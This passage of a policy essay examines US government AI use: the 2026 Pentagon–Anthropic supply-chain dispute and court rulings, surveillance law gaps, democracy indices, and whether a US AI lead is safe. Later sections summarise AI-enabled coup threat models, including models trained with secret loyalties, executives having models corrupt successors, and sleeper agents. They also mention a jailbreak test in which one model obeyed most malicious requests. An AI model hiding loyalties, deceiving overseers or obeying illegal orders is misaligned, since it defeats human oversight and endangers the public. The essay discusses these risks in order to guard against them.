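But the IRS exchange very probably broke the tax law, and two judges have found the campaign against student protesters unconstitutional, though higher courts may disagree. The legality of the face scans is less clear, but they are abuse at least in that people cannot refuse them and have no effective way to contest the result.

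Critics say that tools built for non-citizens are also used on citizens and protesters. ICE's privacy documents show this for citizens, whose photographs the government keeps, and the court record shows it for foreign protesters. The evidence is weaker for protesters who are citizens. NDTV's *Advanced AI Systems To License Plate Readers* describes the tools as ways to track protesters, while DHS says they help officers identify people and follow leads. Officers can scan a citizen at a protest, but that does not show that ICE keeps a list of its critics.

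Agencies have long used SAVE, a DHS service, to check whether immigrants qualify for benefits. The department's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2026) describes how states also use it to look for non-citizens on their voter rolls. SAVE now searches Social Security records, which may still list people as non-citizens after they become citizens. A citizen with an outdated record may therefore have to prove her citizenship to stay on the roll.

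## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The government responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, under laws that Congress wrote to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. A federal judge in California ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law.

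### From a contract to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which Trump calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. The two sides do not dispute most of its facts.

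The Pentagon already had looser terms than ordinary customers. It could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not seem worried by those two limits at first, since while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to other companies too.

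Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which a better model might change. He also said AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, a problem that would get worse as models improve.

Pentagon officials feared that a supplier could interfere in operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to either limit. An Anthropic executive, talking with one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's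 leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential.

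Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, relying on a memo in which Michael called the company an unacceptable threat. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract terms and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

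### Why "lawful" settles less than it seems to

A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes protects people only as far as the law does, and American law does little to restrict the government from buying personal data. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police usually need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location records from the phone company. But many phone apps also collect location data, which data brokers sell. Government lawyers argue that buying data that anyone can buy is not a search, and *Carpenter* did not settle the question.

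Pentagon agencies have acted on that argument. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for it. The NSA later told him it bought records of Americans' internet connections, though not what they sent. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Internal rules limit what the Pentagon's intelligence agencies may do with bought data, but the executive branch can rewrite those rules itself.

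An agency could therefore probably buy location data on millions of Americans and have an AI model analyse it without asking a judge. The data usually comes without names, but where a phone is kept at night tends to reveal who owns it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 phones were at a protest and an analyst needs half an hour to identify each owner and write a short file. The work would take one analyst 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years full-time, but many copies of a model could finish it in a day. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), cites recent research showing that language models can already identify people from supposedly anonymous data on a large scale.

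The effect of an "all lawful uses" clause also depends on who decides what is lawful. The Pentagon's own lawyers would usually decide first, and in classified work they might be the only ones who do. The government's lawyers and a secret court considered the NSA's bulk collection of phone records lawful for years before an appeals court disagreed.

The law restricts autonomous weapons even less. No American statute bans them. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban the weapons, and the Pentagon can change it without Congress's approval.

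None of this shows that the Pentagon intended to do either thing. Judge Lin's account of the facts mentions no such plan, so the dispute was about what the Pentagon would be free to do later.

### Two statutes and two judgments

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that the global trade in electronics had left the Pentagon open to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert those systems. He must first determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

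The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that it covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but the secretary can skip this if he finds an urgent national security interest, as Hegseth did. Challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*), so Anthropic needed two lawsuits.

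| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao; Karen Henderson dissented |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate against speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get due process? | No, it had no notice beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
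| Result | The designation and Hegseth's wider ban were unlawful | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

Judge Lin had temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In her final judgment, she held that § 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also failed to show Congress that he had considered less drastic measures. The government conceded that no statute supported his ban on all commercial activity with the company. Judge Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

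The D.C. Circuit's majority read the newer statute much more broadly. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", RedState reports, but held that its motives did not matter. The majority also found that the Pentagon had good reason to worry, because Claude had refused some government requests and a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when needed, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

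Henderson argued in dissent that Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds limits into its product. Under the majority's ruling, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

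The dissent seems more persuasive on this point. Many photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes, and under the majority's reading their makers might be manipulating them too. The secretary would still have to find that excluding a supplier was necessary for national security, but very few companies would fall outside the definition.

The two courts also disagreed about what Anthropic can do. Judge Lin found that once the Pentagon has installed Claude, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see how it is used. The company therefore has no technical means to enforce its two limits on a model already in use. The majority said that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both can be true, because the company could train the next version to refuse more. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that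 the government dropped its claim about installed models and that the majority relied on possible updates. But the Pentagon tests each new model before deciding whether to install it, so it could probably reject one that refused too much. Testing would be less likely to catch a refusal that appeared only in rare circumstances.

### Whether the government retaliated against speech

Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public statements about AI safety and that the government's measures harmed the company. They disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January about AI abuses in democracies. It acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term,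 according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Judge Lin gave more weight to how the government acted and what officials wrote. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and nothing in the record described the company as a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". She concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. The government had also kept discussing Mythos with Anthropic, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

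The dates alone don't show whether Amodei's refusal of the contract term or his criticism of it led to the designation, because he did both in the same public statement. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, since he told Anthropic how it could avoid the designation two days before that statement. Michael's memo supports Judge Lin and is hard to reconcile with Katsas's finding of "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation.

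Anthropic's refusal was probably the main cause and its public criticism an additional one. The courts also asked somewhat different questions. Judge Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motive and, if so, whether the government could show it would have done the same anyway, while Katsas asked whether Anthropic had proved that its speech caused the designation. Judge Lin was also reviewing more than the designation. A failed contract negotiation might explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it does not explain why the government's housing finance agency had to stop too, or why a defence contractor could not use Claude for unrelated work.

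Under the law as it stood in November 2026, one set of the government's measures was illegal and the other was legal. The episode does not fit the other definition of abuse, coercing someone who cannot contest it, because Anthropic could afford two lawsuits and won one of them. Smaller suppliers might have had to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offered.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Barak, speaking for himself and not his employer, describes terms that look surprisingly similar to the ones Anthropic wanted. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to direct lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, including by analysing commercially available data about them. OpenAI will not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, for now, and has promised to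 announce any change. The company also runs its own safeguards and posts engineers with the Pentagon.

Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI's presumably has one too. How that clause fits with OpenAI's safeguards depends on wording the public has seen only in excerpts. Amodei, whose company had just lost the business to OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

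Barak argues that the wording matters less than whether OpenAI can detect misuse, and that mass surveillance should be easier to detect than a single crime because it requires so many queries. A commenter under *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* replied that each query could look like ordinary data analysis, that the work is classified, and that OpenAI may not keep records of it. The commenter also quoted Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, who said that a contractor usually cannot end a contract even if the government has broken it.

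The commenter's doubts seem justified. Microsoft did not know what Unit 8200 was storing on its servers until journalists told it, and that work was not even subject to American secrecy rules. Still, OpenAI's terms, as Barak describes them, cover the gap in the law on bought data, which a promise only to obey the law would not.

OpenAI's safeguards also raise a problem for the D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713. If training Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulation, safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from analysing Americans' data probably do too. Whether a supplier is a security risk would then depend largely on whether the secretary objects to its limits. Some employees of OpenAI and Google seem to have seen this danger. They filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States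 Department of War*.

### Claude in the Iran war and the request for a rehearing

The Pentagon kept using Claude after calling Anthropic a threat. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was still using it to support the bombing of Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military says humans make the final decisions.

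Hegseth had allowed up to six months for a transition, so continuing to use Claude did not break his order. But this continued use weakens the Pentagon's claim that the danger was urgent, which was its reason for acting before Anthropic could respond. Anthropic's two limits did not rule out this use either, as long as people chose the targets.

The war also influenced the courts. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

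MeriTalk reports that Michael said in June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major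 cases since 2018.

### Who should set the limits

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control of the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". This is a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Many people like Anthropic's two limits, but another company might refuse to let its model help defend an ally because it wanted to keep selling in China. An officer trying to stop a missile attack also should not have to call a supplier for permission.

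The argument justifies buying from another company, which Amodei repeatedly offered to make easier, but not punishing a company for declining to sell. It also depends on voters knowing what the government is doing, and for almost 30 years they did not know that the NSA was copying telegrams.

One reason to let a company refuse is that it knows where its own product fails. Refusal can also bring a dispute into the open, as it did here, whereas the telegraph companies that quietly cooperated after 1945 helped keep the secret. But a single refusal provides little protection when other suppliers are available. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue, but its refusal also brought it benefits. The April order, quoted in Reason (2026), cites Amodei telling his staff that the public saw them as heroes and that their app was second in the App Store. Anthropic's limit on surveillance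 also protects only Americans, not the foreigners whom American agencies watch most.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Anthropic in court, but its analyst Matthew Guariglia argues that Congress should protect people's privacy by law rather than leave it to closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company. His post was reprinted as Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*. A statute could bind every agency and every supplier, including suppliers that raise no objections. It could also close the gap on bought data, which the House tried to do in 2024.

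This is the best of the three answers, though Congress has given little reason to expect it soon. A new law might also permit what Anthropic refused to do, much as Congress authorised a version of Bush's secret surveillance after the press exposed it. But legislators would have to vote for such a law in public, while the Pentagon and its suppliers can agree on a contract in private.

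## The arguments for and against treating the United States as a risk

The usual argument for trusting the United States with a lead in AI relies on its institutions rather than the character of its officials. If officials misuse the technology, reporters can expose them, judges can stop them, and voters can remove the president who appointed them. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* thought these checks would also help stop anyone who tried to seize power with an early AGI. Another pointed out that Americans can change direction every four years, whereas China might not get the chance before AI settles who holds power.

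Good evidence supports part of this argument. The political scientist Christian Davenport compared 137 countries in *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (2007) and found that democracies generally repress their own citizens less, though this is less reliable during violent conflict. Domestic checks also ended COINTELPRO and the bulk collection of phone records, while no comparable checks protected people in Xinjiang.

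But these checks are slow, and they do much less for foreigners. In August 1968 a majority of Americans told Gallup that sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake, yet the last combat troops did not leave until 1973. The person who started the forum discussion asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each government's AGI. American elections sometimes help foreigners, as when Biden lifted the first sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, but foreigners had no say in that, and Trump later imposed harsher sanctions.

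Slow correction of abuses is still much better than none, so the checks on the American government are a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. But they are not a good reason to exempt the United States from precautions, because those checks, which include courts, warrants and inspectors, are themselves precautions.

### How well American democracy is working

The argument also depends on the checks still working. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg measures democracy by asking more than 4,200 experts about their countries. Its main index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with limits on the executive, such as independent courts and an effective legislature.

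Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, conclude that in 2025 the United States stopped being a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. Its score fell to its 1965 level. The measure of how far Congress limits the president lost a third of its value in one year and reached its lowest point in over a century, while the measures of elections barely changed. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) explains that V-Dem now classes the country as an electoral democracy, which still has free and fair elections but weaker limits on those who win them.

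Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) is milder. It still rates the United States "Free", with 81 points out of 100, down from 84. L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) reports that this is the lowest American score since the 100-point scale began in 2002 and the same as South Africa's. Freedom House reports that no other country rated Free fell further in 2025. Democracy Without Borders notes that the United States has lost 12 points in 20 years, compared with an average of four in the European Union. The United States lost only three of those 12 points in 2025, so most of the decline came before Trump's second term.

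Freedom House gives full marks to US elections for president and Congress, but two points out of four for how far elected representatives determine policy. Trump issued more than 220 executive orders in 2025, more than in his whole first term. Judges blocked many of them, including one that would have required voters to prove their citizenship. But the Supreme Court often let the administration's measures take effect while the lawsuits continued. In August 2025 the administration cancelled billions of dollars of foreign aid that Congress had approved, and the Court later let the cancellation go ahead without deciding whether it was legal.

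Indices like these depend on judgment. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, show little sign of a worldwide decline. They suggested that the experts who score countries may have become gloomier or stricter. Most American political scientists are also on the left, which could lower the scores of a Republican president. V-Dem recalculates its whole series each year, so a comparison with 1965 may change in a later edition. Freedom House long relied on American government grants and lost many of them in 2025, which might bias it in either direction.

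Relying on the exact figures would therefore be a mistake, and "a third of its value" does not mean that Congress lost a third of its powers. But many of the events behind the scores are matters of fact. Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the board that oversees surveillance, and the House held only 362 votes in 2025, its second-lowest total since 2001.

The two organisations also agree that Congress and the courts have weakened as checks on the government, and that Congress was the weakest check in 2025. Elections, the strongest check, still remove people from power, and a new Democratic majority will take over in January 2027. The weakness of Congress and the courts hurts the argument from checks, because they are supposed to restrain a government between elections, which come every two or four years.

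### Power without a rival

Some writers on international relations would distrust a dominant United States even if all its domestic checks worked. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that unbalanced power is dangerous whoever holds it. A state with no equal can make mistakes and act on impulse because no other state is strong enough to punish it. Waltz expected the United States to keep frightening other countries even when it meant well.

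Tyler Cowen makes a similar argument in Marginal Revolution. He writes that the United States is not always a force for good and might become worse if unconstrained, and he offers the Vietnam War as the least controversial example. The war shows that a democracy can do enormous harm, since it killed well over a million Vietnamese, and American governments misled voters about it for years. It is weaker evidence about unconstrained power, because the United States had a nuclear-armed rival throughout the war, and fear of Chinese intervention helped dissuade it from invading North Vietnam.

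Comparing American conduct before and after the Soviet collapse is a better test. In *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (2023), Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft counted almost 400 American military interventions from 1776 to 2019, about half of them since 1950 and more than a quarter since the end of the Cold War. That is more than three a year after 1991, compared with fewer than two and a half a year in the four decades before. Kushi and Toft point out that the rate stayed high even though the country faced fewer direct threats.

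This fits Waltz's argument, but it does not show that American conduct got worse. The count includes threats and displays of force as well as wars, so a naval demonstration counts as much as the invasion of Iraq. Some interventions protected people, such as the no-fly zone for Kurds in northern Iraq after 1991. The attacks of September 2001 explain some of the increase. The two deadliest American wars since 1945, in Korea and Vietnam, happened while the Soviet Union existed. The figures suggest that the United States uses force more readily without a rival, but not that it kills more people.

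Defenders can also point to American restraint during the atomic monopoly. But much of that restraint came from fear of the Soviet army, as Waltz would have predicted.

Cowen wants the United States to keep developing the technology and buying it for defence rather than give up its lead. He also wants to revive some of the anti-war left's and libertarians' suspicion of their own government.

### What the democratic peace does and does not cover

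The best-known evidence against treating the United States as a risk is that established democracies very rarely go to war with each other. The political scientist Jack Levy wrote in 1988 that this came "as close as anything we have to an empirical law" in international relations. Leaders who need votes may be reluctant to start expensive or deadly wars, and democracies may trust each other to compromise. If so, a democracy with a large lead in AI should be fairly safe for other democracies.

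Some scholars doubt the explanation. Democracies were rare before 1945, and for most of the time since then they shared an enemy in the Soviet Union, so common interests may have kept the peace. But the pattern has lasted for decades since the Soviet collapse, which makes it hard to attribute to the Cold War alone.

The finding that democracies rarely fight each other cannot predict how the United States would use a lead against China, because democracies fight other kinds of state fairly often. It also covers only open war, and the United States has used other methods against foreign leaders and allies. The CIA helped to overthrow elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. The United States also read the diplomatic messages of its allies Italy and Spain, and its sanctions list includes ICC judges from Canada, France and Japan. AI may make such methods easier to use, in which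 case peace between democracies would give their citizens less protection from a stronger government.

If domestic limits on leaders keep the peace, it should become less secure as those limits weaken. It is too early to say whether the changes that led V-Dem to downgrade the United States will have this effect.

### What happens when software replaces soldiers and officials

Both sides usually assume that a government will continue to need many people to carry out its orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove that need and let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. The paper considers AI far beyond that of 2025, which would surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers.

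Today a president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to guard the buildings, officials to keep the government running and workers to keep the economy going. Many would refuse, and others would hesitate because they expected their colleagues to refuse. If he could order robots and software to do the work instead, he would no longer need to persuade anyone. He would not have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out. Strikes would do little to stop him once machines did the strikers' jobs.

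Forethought identifies three risk factors and proposes safeguards against each.

| Risk factor | How it could lead to a coup | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is openly loyal to a leader | Military robots obey the head of state even when his orders are illegal | AI that must follow the law; no one person in command of enough military AI for a coup |
| AI with secret loyalties | A company's head has its models build successors that secretly serve him, and the army eventually uses them | Independent audits of models, training data and code; military AI from several suppliers |
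| Exclusive access to the best AI | A few executives or officials use it to hack military systems, build weapons in secret or plan a takeover | Sharing capabilities with several independent groups; disclosure of what models can do and how companies use their computing power |

Open loyalty is the easiest to imagine in the United States, because the president is already commander-in-chief. A designer could train a military system to obey both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority. In a crisis, the army might then deploy it before anyone had thought through what it should do if the president's orders broke the law.

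Secret loyalty is harder to arrange. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until a chosen moment, but these are fairly crude, and a company's staff would probably notice an attempt to put one into a major product. Forethought worries that AI will take over the staff's work, and that an executive could then tell one generation of models to corrupt the next with nobody in the company to notice.

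Exclusive access to advanced AI matters even if the army never uses autonomous weapons. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of human-level AI, each working around the clock. An executive or president with sole control of these copies could use them to find gaps in the constitution, plan propaganda or design weapons faster than anyone could respond.

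One objection is that this argument depends on technology that may not arrive soon, or at all. Forethought accepts this dependence but argues that governments need the safeguards in place before the technology exists. It also describes a more gradual route, in which a leader weakens democracy by using AI for surveillance, censorship and political strategy. This route would not require robots or a sudden rebellion, and much of the software already exists.

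One could also object that human refusal was never very reliable. Most officials in Xinjiang sent people to the camps when the police database flagged them, and some Israeli officers approved targets after about 20 seconds. But people who work on a programme can also expose it, as Edward Snowden did with the phone records programme and serving officers did with the Israeli army's use of Lavender. None of them stopped a programme by refusing an order, but each gave the press and courts information to act on. Replacing staff with AI would remove those witnesses, and that could happen long before anyone was able to stage a coup.

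The safeguards also have problems. Soldiers who refuse illegal orders are useful because they can tell which orders are illegal, but Forethought admits that people may not trust AI to make that judgment. A system that refuses too readily could fail in a real attack. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a supplier that trained its AI to refuse some orders, as Forethought advises, might lose its government work. Sharing powerful AI among several groups would also give spies more places to steal it from.

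Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but replies that he could not undo all of them alone, and that some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. The second point is more convincing. Trump's dismissals from the surveillance oversight board suggest that a president who dislikes a safeguard will remove it if he has the power to. Safeguards that Congress writes into law, or that several suppliers build into their systems, would probably last longer.

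### Whether an American lead prevents something worse

Many people who accept these dangers still think the United States has to stay ahead, because China would be worse. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls AGI the most powerful weapon people will ever make and says that free countries twice came close to losing to totalitarian ones in the last century. He argues that whoever dominates AI may dominate the world, and concludes that "all paths to safe AGI flow through American hegemony".

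Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the case in more detail. Anthropic wants democracies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software flaws, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had a defence. It also thinks a close race would make companies on both sides less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When an American government centre tested models using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

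Anthropic competes with these companies and would gain from restrictions on them, but there are reasons to fear Chinese misuse apart from Anthropic's claims. The Chinese government has already used software to choose huge numbers of people for detention, and Chinese citizens have far fewer ways to resist than Americans do.

One of Anthropic's reasons, however, applies to both countries. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers and that powerful AI may remove this limit. Forethought starts from the same observation and applies it to democracies, while *2028* applies it only to authoritarian governments. *2028* does not discuss misuse by the American government, though Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has considered it elsewhere.

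Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every kind of mental work, is also a case against racing. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other country's armed forces. If the United States built it, the few people who controlled it, whether in a company or a government agency, would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army, and American democracy would depend on their goodwill. A race would make this worse because the project would have to be fast and secret, leaving the public and Congress little chance to decide who should control the result. Racing could also provoke China to attack first, or end with the winner losing control of the system.

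They therefore describe the two countries as facing a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They reject the view that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. The table gives their illustrative values for the trust dilemma, where higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
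| United States holds back | 10 for each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

With these values, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that China will too. If *p* is that chance, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which are equal when *p* is one in nine. But if winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever China did, and the two countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

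The argument over racing depends heavily on what an American victory would be worth. Aschenbrenner thinks it would make the world safer, while Katzke and Futerman think the winner might lose its own democracy or lose control of the AI. Deciding whether to race therefore requires assessing how dangerous the United States would be with superintelligence, as well as the danger from China.

Aschenbrenner also doubts that an agreement to hold back would last, because when a technology is improving quickly, a country that breaks the agreement can soon overtake those that keep it. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need data centres and energy on a scale that other countries could detect. The dispute is partly about engineering, and a failure of inspection would do great harm, so it seems reasonable to want a working inspection system before relying on an agreement.

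Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, where Katzke also works, says that people who favour racing assume, but rarely defend, that American domination of the world would be good if it were possible. He also doubts that such domination is possible. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the governments it wanted. China might therefore be able to resist even if the United States had a large lead in AI, and the two countries might end up in a standoff like the Cold War.

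If Mateusz is right, the fear that any one country will take over the world is exaggerated. But a government does not need that much power to be dangerous at home. AI that could not defeat China's army might still be enough to watch American protesters or identify every official who talks to a reporter.

### When the choice is a few months of lead

A commenter in the forum discussion objected to the question, arguing that people rarely have to choose between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. The commenter suggested that a more realistic choice is between China reaching AGI six to 12 months after the United States and reaching it three to six months after.

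This changes what opponents of a precaution have to show. Suppose a rule on government use of AI would shorten the American lead from seven months to six. Its opponents would need to explain how China could use AI in that extra month to do something worse than what the rule prevents. Much of what people fear from Chinese AI, such as surveillance of Chinese citizens, would hardly depend on the month, but an attack on American computer networks might, if defenders needed the time to repair their software.

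The objection is much weaker if AI starts to improve itself quickly. Anthropic expects AI to speed up AI research, and a lead of a few months could then mean a large difference in capability. This would make the lead more valuable, but it would also make whoever controlled it more dangerous.

### The effects of distrust

Some people who accept that the United States can misuse AI still think calling it a bad actor is unwise. Chinese officials often answer criticism of Xinjiang by pointing to American abuses, and a label that covers both governments can make them sound equally bad. The label might also push other countries towards Chinese technology. In the second of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, cheap Chinese data centres and models spread through poorer countries and give Beijing influence over those countries.

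Misplaced trust also does harm. Most of Crypto AG's customers kept their machines even after newspapers reported the sabotage. When Europeans distrusted the United States, they did not usually turn to China. The EU's highest court struck down two data agreements, and Biden responded with new limits on surveillance. The International Criminal Court replaced Microsoft's office software with a German package. Both cases led to more protection or more choice, with no obvious benefit to China.

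Poorer countries may not have those options. A government that cannot afford its own data centres may have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and warnings about one will help the other. Such a government should presumably be given the same information about both. Criticising American surveillance while ignoring Xinjiang helps the Chinese government. Critics of China's conduct in Xinjiang are also easier to dismiss as partisans if they say nothing about American surveillance.

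Many foreigners have already become less trusting of the United States. In ten high-income countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed in spring 2025, a median of 35 percent of people had a favourable view of the United States, down from 51 percent a year earlier. Favourable views of China rose from 23 to 32 percent. The change came within months of Trump's return to office, so people were probably reacting to his government more than forming a lasting judgment about the country. Pew took these polls before the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court or cut foreigners off from Fable and Mythos.

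Some people who distrusted the United States still saw it as a friend. In a Pew survey of Canadians that spring, 59 percent named the United States as the greatest threat to their country, and 55 percent named it as their country's most important ally.

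## How analysts and AI companies count their own government's misuse

Some Canadians saw the United States as both a threat and an ally. But a threat model for AI sets out who might misuse it and how, so anyone writing one has to decide whether to include their own government. People who broadly agree about what AI could do make this decision quite differently.

### Amodei's ranking

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, a month before Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. In it he ranks the actors he most fears will use AI to seize or entrench power: first the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He does not name the United States in second place, but it leads the other democracies in AI by a wide margin, so it must be the main country he has in mind.

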